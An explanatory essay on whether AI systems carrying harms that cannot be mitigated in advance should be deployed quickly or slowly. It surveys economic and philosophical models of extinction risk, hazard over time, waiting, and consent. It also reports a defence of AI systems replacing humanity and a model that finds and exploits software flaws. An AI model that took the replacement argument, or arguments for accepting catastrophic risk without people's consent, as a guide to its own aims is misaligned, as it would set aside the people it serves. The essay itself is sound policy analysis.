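# When AI Harms Cannot Be Mitigated in Advance: The Case for Fast and for Slow Deployment

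## What is an unmitigable harm, and what would a "valley" of such harms be?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) distinguish developing a more capable system from deploying it, which means putting it to use outside the laboratory. Between the two steps, they usually test the system for dangerous abilities and add safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons. The debate over fast and slow deployment is about systems that are ready but carry a grave risk that no known safeguard removes. Their makers can release them anyway, wait, or never release them.

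All of these options have serious backing. Sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised not to develop or deploy a system at all if no mitigation could keep its risks below thresholds set beforehand. For some risks, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends caution until developers have established adequate safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), by contrast, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many cases he still advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through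 a minefield*, named the dilemma the AI deployment problem. A developer who moves too fast may cause a catastrophe, but moving too slowly may leave somebody less cautious to cause it.

Mitigation in advance is anything done before a system is deployed that lowers the chance or size of a harm. Mitigation after the fact is anything done once a harm has begun to appear, such as withdrawing the system, repairing the damage or adapting to it. An unmitigable harm is one that no available step taken in advance would make less likely or less severe. The word "available" is the hardest part of this definition to pin down, because a step can be available to a government but not to a company, next year but not today, or only with sacrifices nobody will accept. Never deploying a system would prevent most of the harm it could do, so the definition also assumes that somebody will eventually deploy that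 system or one like it.

### The valley

Suppose that AI systems become steadily more capable. Early systems are too weak to do grave harm, and much later ones may come with working defences, perhaps because the systems themselves help people build them. The valley is the stretch in between, where AI can do grave harm and no mitigation in advance works. The phrase "valley of unmitigable harms" is a metaphor rather than an established term, and no published work appears to have coined it.

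The closest published term uses "valley" in a different sense. *Valley of bad civilizational adequacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that moderately better public policy (cheap energy, denser housing, easier immigration for skilled workers) might at first raise the danger from AI by speeding up its arrival before society is wise enough to handle it. A reader's comment on the post is closer to the sense used here. It describes the valley as the place where capability has outgrown collective good sense, and adds that people had the same worry about machine guns and nuclear weapons.

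*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives a formal model of this shape. It treats the attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D, and examines what happens as both grow in a fixed ratio. In its models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growth favours the attacker at low levels of investment and the defender at high ones. A border wall shows why. A wall along half the border is of little use because the attacker can go round it, so a wall along the whole border protects far more than twice as well. Growing investment on both sides helps the attacker as long as there are gaps to exploit, and helps the defender once nearly everything is covered.

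War on the Rocks published a plain account of the software case, which a toy calculation can illustrate. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find any one of them with the same probability p, independently of each other. The attacker can use the flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses, which number 100 × p × (1 − p) on average. Better tools therefore make the world more dangerous at first and then less, as the number of usable flaws rises from 9 with weak tools (p = 0.1) to 25 with middling tools (p = 0.5), then falls back to 9 with excellent tools (p = 0.9).

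Staff at the AI company Anthropic expect something of this kind. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a model that finds and exploits software flaws. They predicted that such models will help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but wrote that attackers may have the advantage in the short term and that "the transitional period may be tumultuous regardless". They also reported that over 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched. The toy calculation is unrealistic here because it treats a flaw as closed as soon as the defender finds it.

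That weakness matters for the argument about speed, because the effect of faster progress depends on what ends the valley. If it ends when models are capable enough to find and repair every flaw, faster progress brings safety nearer. If it ends at a certain date, by which hospitals have installed their patches and legislatures have passed their laws, faster progress only makes the danger start earlier and last longer. Real cases probably mix the two. The valley may also never end, and Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence, for example, is unlikely to meet the conditions under which the defender eventually wins.

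### What "cannot be mitigated" can mean

People who call a harm unmitigable may have any of four different claims in mind, and the claims support different decisions.

The strongest claim is that mitigation is impossible in principle, but good AI examples are hard to find. The best candidate is probably a harmful skill that is identical to a useful one. Carlini and colleagues observed that the improvements that made their model better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. This observation about one model is far from proof that nobody could separate the two uses, even by controlling who gets access. The claim is often confused with a different one, that some harms cannot be mitigated after the fact. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, remark that some effects, such as loss of life, may be impossible to mitigate altogether, since rebuilding a city does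 not bring back its dead. An irreversible death may still have been easy to prevent. The three philosophers also accept ordinary preventive measures, such as developing an antiviral against a known threat.

A weaker claim is that mitigation is not possible yet. In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company would not make its Mythos Preview model generally available, and said the reason was that safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs still needed work. Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first. This kind of claim implies that mitigation will become possible at some date, even if nobody knows when, and the deployment decision depends on how far off that date is.

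Mitigation may also be impossible for one actor alone. In February, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had rewritten its safety policy partly because the strongest protections in the old version might prove impossible without collective action. It cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. This example is therefore also a case of "not yet". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published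 examples with smaller, cheaper models that were already public. When a capability is that widespread, one company's restraint reduces only part of the danger.

Lastly, mitigation may be possible only after the harm appears, because until then nobody knows what to fix. For example, institutions may hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems seem efficient. Even if no one intends harm, the bad decisions may be scattered across many firms and offices, so people see the pattern only when they pool reports of failures. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, modelled harms that regulators can discover only through real-world use and found that this kind of learning generally favours faster adoption.

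In all four cases, mitigation can make a model less useful. A developer can remove a model's knowledge of virology to hinder bioterrorists, but students and medical researchers then lose access to that knowledge too. People who say a harm cannot be mitigated sometimes mean that mitigating it would make the product worse.

### Changing the system and changing the world around it

Society can sometimes reduce harm from an AI model even when no safeguard on the model works. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes harm as a chain in which a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Capability-modifying interventions act on the first two links by changing what a model can do or who can access it, through safety training, filters or staged release.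 Adaptation takes the capability and its spread as given and acts on the later links.

Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up secret files. The company can respond in three ways without changing the AI model. It can help to avoid the attack by making staff names and contact details harder to collect. It can defend against it by training employees to spot such emails and by letting very few people open the most sensitive files. It can also prepare a remedy, such as planting false documents among the real ones so that some of what a thief sells is worthless.

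Bernardi and colleagues expect adaptation to matter more over time, because controls on developers become less effective as more developers appear. In 2020, the computing power used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 about 29 organisations had trained a total of 56 models, each using more computing power than GPT-3.

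Adaptation can take place before a harm occurs as well as after it. A hospital's backup generator runs after a cyberattack has cut the power, but the hospital has to install it beforehand. Bernardi and colleagues call such preparation proactive adaptation and contrast it with reactive adaptation, which begins once harm appears. They mention governments that have rerun elections after manipulation, which a country could also do if AI-made forgeries had misled its voters. Proactive adaptation counts as mitigation in advance if it happens before deployment.

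This makes it harder for a harm to count as unmitigable. Every filter would have to fail, and generators, training, patches, laws and emergency plans would all have to be useless, too late or too expensive. They could be too late because adaptation can be very slow. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

### Hazard rate, state hazard and step hazard

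Comparing fast and slow deployment requires a way to describe danger over time. The hazard rate is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. At a steady hazard rate of 1% a month, the chance of a catastrophe is about 6% over six months and about 11% over a year.

A state hazard grows the longer a condition lasts. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, which traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an asteroid hitting the Earth, which is more likely to have happened by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it could. A publicly available model that helps criminals find software flaws poses a state hazard for as long as the flaws stay unfixed.

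A step hazard comes from moving to a new level of capability, however long the move takes. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, treats the first superintelligent system as a step hazard. The danger spikes when people create the system and then stops growing, either because the catastrophe has happened or because a well-behaved superintelligence can prevent other catastrophes.

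Hurrying through a valley reduces the state hazard because people spend less time exposed to it. It doesn't reduce a step hazard, and may increase it if people take the step less carefully. Working out the total risk takes some calculation, but the case for speed is strongest when the danger is mostly state hazard.

### The argument for speed

Stated in full, the argument runs as follows. Beside each premise stands the question that tests it.

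1. No step that anyone could take before deployment, within the time a delay would provide and at a bearable cost, would make the harm less likely or less severe. (*How much safety does a delay buy? What happened when a company held back a model that finds software flaws? How can a decision-maker judge whether mitigation is still possible?*)
2. Somebody will deploy the system, or one equally dangerous, sooner or later. (*Does delay still help if others go ahead?*)
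3. Waiting brings no other benefit large enough to make up for what it costs. (*If waiting does not make a system safer, is there any reason to wait?*)
4. The danger grows with time spent in the valley, and faster deployment shortens that time. (*Does crossing a dangerous period faster lower the total risk?*)
5. Real use reveals harms that testing cannot. (*Does deployment reveal harms that testing cannot?*)
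6. If a failure is coming anyway, an earlier one does less damage. (*If failure is certain, is an early failure a smaller one?*)

Conclusion: faster deployment is better.

If premises 1 to 3 hold, there is no case for delay, because waiting adds no safety, the system is coming regardless, and nothing else makes the wait worthwhile. Premise 3 is easy to overlook, but *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) shows why it is needed. In its economic model, a harmful technology can become safe at a rate λ, which stays level or falls as the scale of use rises, because harms at large scale are harder to mitigate. Waiting is then valuable for two reasons: the technology may become safe in the meantime, and there is time to learn how dangerous it is. An unmitigable harm amounts to setting λ to zero, which removes the first reason for waiting but not the second.

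Premises 4 to 6 are each a separate reason to hurry, and any of them could matter even if premise 1 were somewhat false. In that case, whether to delay depends on how much risk the delay removes compared with how much it adds. McAleese's test is that a year's delay is worthwhile if that year's safety research removes more risk than the waiting adds.

However, whether premise 1 is true, and what follows from it, depends on why the harm cannot be mitigated in advance. If mitigation is impossible in principle, the premise is true without qualification. If mitigation is just not possible yet, the premise is true for a short delay but false for a long enough one. If one company cannot mitigate the harm alone, the premise may hold for that company but fail for a government, or for several companies acting together. If people can mitigate the harm only after it appears, the premise holds but favors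 a small deployment that its makers can still undo, since mitigation after the fact is worth little if nobody can withdraw the system.

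## If waiting does not make a system safer, is there any reason to wait?

If nothing done before deployment would make a system safer, its developer loses the usual reason to delay. Whether to release it at once still depends on what people lose while they wait, what else they might gain in that time, and how well they would do without the system.

### What another month has to buy

Take a developer with a finished system that might cause a catastrophe on release. Let Δp be the amount by which one more month of work would lower the chance of that catastrophe. Let V be the value that the catastrophe would destroy, and B whatever people lose because the system arrives a month later, including any danger they run in the meantime. Waiting the month pays only if

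Δp × V > B

Suppose a catastrophe would kill 100 million people, and the system would otherwise save 50,000 lives a month. A month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.05 percentage points, since 0.05% of 100 million is 50,000. How much a delay lowers that chance depends on how productive safety research is, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) allows for the possibility that stronger models make it more productive.

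For an unmitigable harm, Δp is zero, so the left side of the inequality is zero however terrible the catastrophe would be. Any delay that does any harm is therefore a pure loss. After a month's wait, the developer faces the same gamble, and some of the people the system would have saved have died. Waiting doesn't improve the gamble, so the choice is between deploying now and never deploying.

The inequality only compares launching today with launching next month, so it can't settle whether to launch at all. If waiting can't reduce the chance of catastrophe, Δp = 0 whether that chance is 1% or 90%. To justify deploying now, the argument for speed also needs either premise 2, that somebody will deploy such a system anyway, or a reason to think that taking the risk is better than going without the system.

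Binder stated an early version of this condition in 2021, in a model that Bostrom calls minimalist. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Each year humanity runs a small risk h of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war. A superintelligent system would end those dangers if it worked as intended, and would kill everyone if it didn't. If the chance of failure at time t is p(t), the chance that humanity comes through is

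e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t))

which is the chance of surviving until launch multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds. The best moment to launch comes when the chance of success is growing, in proportional terms, at exactly the rate h. With a background risk of 0.1% a year and a failure risk that falls by a tenth each year, humanity should launch once the failure risk is down to about 1%. If the failure risk has stopped falling, it should launch at once, even at awful odds.

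This model rules out never launching because a constant background risk eventually kills everyone, and any gamble is better than certain extinction. If measures such as treaties and vaccines could drive the background risk towards zero, humanity would have a decent chance of surviving without the system, and never launching would again be a serious option.

The now-or-never result also assumes that the developer learns nothing by waiting. Suppose a successful launch is worth 100, a catastrophe 0, and never launching 40. The developer knows that the risk of catastrophe is either 10% or 90%, with equal probability, and can't change it. Launching now is worth 50 on average, which beats 40. If a few months of testing would reveal which risk is the true one, the developer could launch in the good case, which is worth 90, and abandon the system in the bad case, which is worth 40. The average is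 then 65, so testing is worth up to 15 even though it doesn't make the system safer.

Testing has this value only if its result could change the decision. If never launching were worth 3 instead of 40, the developer should launch even at a 90% risk, so testing would be pointless. The value of testing therefore depends heavily on how bad life without the system would be.

### Growth against extinction

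In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for much faster economic growth. The models leave out safety research. Jones accepts that delay may be best while the risk can still fall, and offers the calculations for the point when it can fall no further, as is the case with a harm that cannot be mitigated.

In the simpler model, using advanced AI for T years multiplies each person's consumption by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk of extinction. Another year of use brings more growth but might end everything. It is worthwhile until

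v = g/δ

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. Jones takes g to be 10%, which is five times the usual American rate, and tries δ at 1%, a figure that the paper freely admits is made up. The ratio g/δ is then 10. Society should go on using AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption to them instead of six.

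How soon they get there depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so well-being can grow without limit. When γ is 2 or more, well-being can't rise above a certain level, however rich people become.

With γ at 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold before society should stop. That takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has grown by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%. With γ at 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, at a risk of 2%. These results assume a yearly risk of 1%, which is a made-up number. At 2% a year, the ratio g/δ is 5, which is below 6 from the start, so society shouldn't use the AI at all, even with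 γ at 1.

Jones's other model is closer to a release decision, because the extinction risk comes all at once when society adopts the technology. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and it may also halve the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest extinction risk at which adopting AI is better than never adopting it.

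| What AI brings if it goes well | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

When well-being has a ceiling, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because the gain, like the loss from extinction, is measured in years of life. In this model, each added year is worth as much as the last, while each added dollar is worth less as a person gets richer. The case for taking a risk that can't be mitigated therefore depends far more on what AI might do for medicine than on what it might do for incomes.

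Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious result with similar tools. They consider AI that can do every job better than people, and compare a world that forgoes it to several worlds in which it takes over the main decisions. They find that a planner acting for everyone may prefer never to develop such AI if no amount of spending can eliminate the extinction risk. As in Jones's model, the result can reverse if well-being has no ceiling. In mainstream economic models, never developing such AI can therefore be the best choice, at least for people with ordinary attitudes to risk.

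A correction to one such calculation is also a small reason for caution about trusting them. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extended Jones's model by adding the choice of pausing. In August 2025 Houlden announced that a coding error had made the program miss the best pauses, and that some pause is worthwhile in certain cases once the error is corrected.

### Risky surgery

Bostrom's argument centres on longer life. He compares developing superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease. Without bypass surgery, the patient will probably live for some months, with a small risk of death each day. The operation might kill the patient, but success would bring many more years in better health. Bostrom sees humanity in the same position because about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die too unless medicine changes radically. Opponents of superintelligence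 often compare building it to Russian roulette, but that comparison makes sense only if the player is safe before pulling the trigger.

The simplest version of the argument takes two life expectancies. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the difference between world life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would let everybody keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching carries a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

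(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. In general, the break-even probability is one minus life expectancy without the technology divided by life expectancy with it. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The 97% figure treats a year of life a thousand years from now as worth as much as next year. Bostrom's later models relax this assumption, and applying their middle settings to the now-or-never choice lowers the break-even considerably. Discounting future years at 3% a year brings it down to 44%. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, it rises to 72%. Allowing for people's reluctance to stake the years they have on a chance of many more lowers it to 61%. These are still enormous risks, but at 61%, unlike at 97%, it is easy to imagine test results that would change the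 decision.

### How long to wait when waiting helps

Bostrom then lets safety work reduce the danger. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one, and the chance that a launch kills everyone falls steadily at a rate r. Life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place when that chance has come down to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

or immediately, if it is already lower. With r at zero this works out at 97%, the same break-even as before, so the now-or-never choice is the special case in which safety work achieves nothing. The waits below follow from this formula.

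| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at the start: 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 31 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The yearly fall is a share of the remaining risk, so at 10% a risk of 50% falls to 45% in the first year.)

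When progress is very slow, it is often best to launch at once because waiting gains so little. A short wait is better if progress is very fast, since the work is soon done. Long waits make sense only when progress falls between these extremes and the starting risk is high. If the starting risk were 99% and nothing could reduce it, the best choice would be never to launch.

Discounting usually lengthens the optimal wait, because it reduces the value of a very long life but has almost no effect on how much dying soon matters. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the wait for a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year grows from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after launch would be far better than life now, discounting shortens the wait, because people who discount the future value the better life less the later it starts.

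Safety research is unlikely to progress at a steady rate, and Bostrom's best-known conclusion depends on this. Before superintelligence exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can examine it, run it under restrictions and use it to help with the safety work. Bostrom expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress at that point, then about a year of fast progress, then several years at roughly the pace before the system existed, and very little after that. Bostrom therefore advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth": in many of the scenarios, the best plan is to pause for some months or a few years between having the system and deploying it, and it can even be worth hurrying through development to reach the period of rapid progress sooner.

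The pause is worthwhile because safety work on the finished system is effective. If a harm could not be mitigated even with the finished system available to study, testing would be the main technical reason left to pause.

Bostrom also models a developer who can test the system before launch. The developer starts with no idea whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between, and runs a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 30% of the time. Such tests can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but they can identify very dangerous systems. The developer does better by launching early after good results and waiting after bad ones than by fixing a launch date in advance.

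Real pauses could go wrong in ways that none of these models include. One that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would help. A temporary pause may also become permanent by default. If the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, each new group may have its own reasons to postpone the launch again. For such reasons, Bostrom says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

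### Whose lives count

Bostrom takes what philosophers call a person-affecting standpoint, which counts the interests of people who already exist and ignores those of people who might be born later. He acknowledges this openly and leaves the impersonal standpoint, which counts both, for later work. Critics reply that the assumption settles the answer in advance, because if extinction takes away only the remaining years of people now alive, and superintelligence could multiply those years by 35, those people should obviously take the gamble.

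Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% and falls by 10% a year. By the waiting formula, launching after 9.4 years gives people alive today their highest life expectancy, about 910 years, and leaves a 19% chance of extinction. Launching after 20 years would lower their life expectancy by about a tenth, to 813 years, and cut the chance of extinction to 6%. Anybody who cared even moderately about future generations would probably choose the longer wait.

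Bostrom acknowledges that people care about their children and grandchildren, who have more time to wait. But people also care about their parents and grandparents, who have less, and Bostrom thinks the two roughly cancel out. This is a fair answer about relatives, but it doesn't address the many people who simply want humanity to continue.

Counting future people doesn't justify delay when the harm is unmitigable, though. It makes V enormous, so even a tiny Δp would justify a long wait, but here Δp is zero, and so is its product with V. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on the impersonal view, even very long delays can be best if they lower the risk. Future people do matter to the choice between deploying now and never deploying, and counting them can favour either option. When AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk in Jones's model falls towards zero as society gives more weight to the future,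 since no amount of wealth is worth losing an endless future. When AI also halves the death rate, later generations live longer too. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, giving the future much more weight then raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

Some defenders of faster development answer that the usual case for delay also depends on contestable values. That case holds that extinction would forfeit an immense future, and that a few years' delay is trivial by comparison. An asteroid that left nothing alive would clearly forfeit that future, but AI systems that replaced humanity might build a civilisation of their own, and if they were conscious, their lives might be as worthwhile as ours. Someone who wants as much well-being as possible, no matter whose, would then need a further reason to call the outcome a disaster. Without one, the defenders say, the case for delay depends on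 a preference for the human species, which must be weighed against the interests of people who will die during the delay.

Many opponents of this view happily admit to the preference and see nothing wrong with it. They also point out that nobody knows whether AI systems would be conscious or would pursue anything of value, and that the stakes are large enough to justify taking time to find out. The defenders reply that AI values might also turn out better than human ones. That reply seems hasty, because replacing humanity would be irreversible and a delay need not be. The uncertainty therefore favours waiting, but here too only if research can reduce it.

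### One gamble for everybody, or certain death for most

Another objection applies even if only living people count. At a 97% risk, launching gives each person a 3% chance of 1,400 more years, an average of 42, which is slightly more than the 40 they could expect without it. A plan that was certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give the rest those 1,400 years would offer each person the same average before anyone was chosen. Bostrom notes that the risk in the model could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Yet hardly anyone would call that plan acceptable. The gamble may well be worse, because it will most likely leave no survivors to carry on.

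The main reply is that life expectancy stops rising at 97%, which does not make that figure morally acceptable. Picking out people and killing them also differs from allowing a technology to go ahead, even at the same odds, and the plan would leave a few people with everything and the rest with nothing. These points have some force, but the more elaborate models treat a chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of an equal share of people, so the objection applies to them too, at lower percentages.

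Jones mentions the same difficulty. The planner in those models considers a 10% chance of extinction as bad as a tenth of the population dying, but Jones grants that many people feel otherwise and would set stricter limits. Growiec and Prettner explain this by suggesting that people may accept a risk to their own lives more readily than a risk to humanity, because their children can outlive them in the first case but not in the second.

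### Other routes to a long life

The surgery comparison assumes that there is no other treatment. If ordinary medicine could slow ageing, life expectancy without superintelligence would be higher and the break-even risk lower. In the simplest model, only a very large improvement would matter much. Doubling remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80 lowers the break-even risk from 97% to 94%, while raising it to 700 years would lower the risk to 50%.

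Bostrom accepts that the prospect of better medicine has a stronger effect on timing. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to delay the launch by 50 years, because most people now alive could expect to live to see it. Critics complain that the paper never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it models the pace of safety work in great detail. Bostrom doesn't expect much soon because new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world. That is plausible for the next few years but much less so for the next few decades, when weaker AI may speed up medical research. The prospect of better medicine is a reason to wait even when Δp is zero, because a patient whose disease has become milder has less reason to risk a dangerous operation.

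### Who gets to accept the risk

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a taxi driver who asks a family whether to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would refuse. The maker of a powerful AI system offers far more than five minutes, but it puts eight billion lives at stake without knowing the odds. Unlike a surgeon, it also hasn't asked for the consent of the people at risk.

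Häggström borrows the term "Faust parameter" from Aaronson, who uses it for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for continued AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately, because the risks add up. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

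Medical consent is hard to apply to a whole society. If everyone had a veto, no large project could go ahead, but under any weaker rule, some people would bear the risk without having agreed to it. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent by democratic means. That would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who understand it, neither of which exists at present.

An advocate of speed can answer that refusing the technology also imposes something on people who never agreed to it. Someone with a fatal illness may very much want to take the risk. In Bostrom's analysis, the old, the sick and the poor generally do better with an earlier launch than the young and comfortable do, so giving priority to the worst-off makes the best launch date earlier. This is a good argument for asking them, but it does little to justify letting a few company heads or political leaders decide.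 Growiec and Prettner observe that the careers of such leaders suggest an unusually low aversion to this sort of risk.

Seeking consent takes time, and is a reason to wait even if waiting makes the system no safer. The evidence so far suggests that people might well refuse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) cites polling by FLI in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A Reuters/Ipsos poll supported this result. If the danger could not be mitigated, no developer could ever meet that condition, and most of those Americans would rather superintelligence were never built than built now.

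## Does crossing a dangerous period faster lower the total risk?

Whether crossing a dangerous period faster lowers the total risk depends on where the danger comes from, and on whether people slow down during the period or wait before entering it. In Bostrom's formula for waiting, AI endangers people at the moment of launch, while premise 4 of the argument for speed is about danger that lasts throughout the period.

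### How hazards add up

To find the risk of a whole period, add up the monthly hazard rates. The sum is the cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of a catastrophe at some point in the period is

1 − e^(−H)

At a steady 1% a month, H is 0.1 after 10 months and 1 after 100 months, so the chances of a catastrophe are 9.5% and 63%. The chance is always lower than H because a later month adds danger only if the earlier ones have passed without a catastrophe.

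State hazard and step hazard enter the sum differently. Suppose that a valley takes T months to cross, that each month in it carries a state hazard of h, and that the steps up in capability along the way carry a step hazard of k in all. Then

H = hT + k

Crossing the period in half the time halves hT but does not reduce k, which may even rise if developers rush and skip tests. If all the danger came from step hazard and k stayed at 0.1, the chance of catastrophe would be 9.5% at any speed.

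*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* applies this accounting to an imaginary AI company. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. One proposed rule would cut the share of computing power used to build more capable models from 50% to 7.7%, lengthening the transition from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer at every level of capability.

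### Danger that depends only on technology

The most developed argument for speed on these grounds is about technology as a whole. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, ask how faster progress affects the chance that humanity ever suffers an existential catastrophe. They define this as extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.

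They first suppose that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. Humanity passes through each level once, and the risk it runs there is the hazard rate at that level multiplied by the time it spends there. The cumulative hazard over all of the future is therefore

X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

where δ(A) is the hazard rate at level A and Ȧ is the speed at which technology passes through that level. A stretch of technology with a hazard rate of 0.5% a year adds 0.2 to the total if humanity takes 40 years over it, and 0.1 if it takes 20.

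If X, the hazard rate added up over all time, is finite, a temporary burst of faster progress lowers it. If X is infinite, a catastrophe is certain eventually, and a temporary burst doesn't change that, but a permanent increase in speed can make X finite. Stopping progress guarantees a catastrophe, because the hazard rate then stays above zero forever and X grows without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a world sent back to 1924. It might be safer at first, but it would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repeats one of them would presumably go wrong.

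Faster progress can still make next year more dangerous, because dangerous technologies arrive sooner. In this model they would arrive eventually anyway, and humanity spends less time with each when progress is faster. But the result is about whether a catastrophe ever happens, not when. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out in conference slides on the paper that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. This reverses the usual picture, in which people who worry about the distant future want to slow down.

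The model makes two large assumptions. The first is that X is finite, which the model gives no reason to expect, so anyone who relies on it has to hope that technology eventually becomes safe. The second is that everything affecting the danger speeds up together, including defences. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that faster growth can raise the total risk if laws and protective tools improve on their own timetable instead. In their example, the hazard rate is the level of technology, A, multiplied by x, which represents those laws and tools and equals 1/(1 + t)² at time t. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, X is 2 and humanity has about a 14% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, X is infinite and the chance is zero.

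This counterexample is at least as relevant to decisions about releasing AI as the main result. When a company releases a model earlier, hospitals don't patch their systems any sooner, and legislatures don't pass laws any sooner. Popular accounts of the paper tend to miss this. Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration*, for instance, argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of 20 means less time exposed to AI's risks, and it concludes that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. This reasoning holds if everything that makes AI safe also arrives four times as fast.

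### Richer societies buy more safety

The paper also gives a reason to expect that danger will eventually fall, which Aschenbrenner explains without mathematics in *Securing Posterity*, published in Works in Progress. A poor society spends nearly everything it has on consumption, so risk grows along with the economy. As people get richer, they value their lives more and move resources into safety until risk begins to fall. Economists call this kind of rise and fall a Kuznets curve and have described a similar one for pollution.

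In the formal version, A is the most that society could consume, and x is the share that it does consume. It gives up the rest for safety, by banning risky products, say, or by paying for systems that detect pandemics. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant. With α above zero, better technology is more dangerous if society does nothing about it. With β larger than α, society could always reduce the danger by keeping its old standard of living and spending all its new wealth on safety.

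A planner then chooses x to make people as well off as possible, while giving less weight to the future than to the present. At first it is best to sacrifice nothing, and the hazard rate climbs. From some date on it is best to sacrifice more and more. In the long run the hazard rate then falls at a yearly rate of

g × (β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1)

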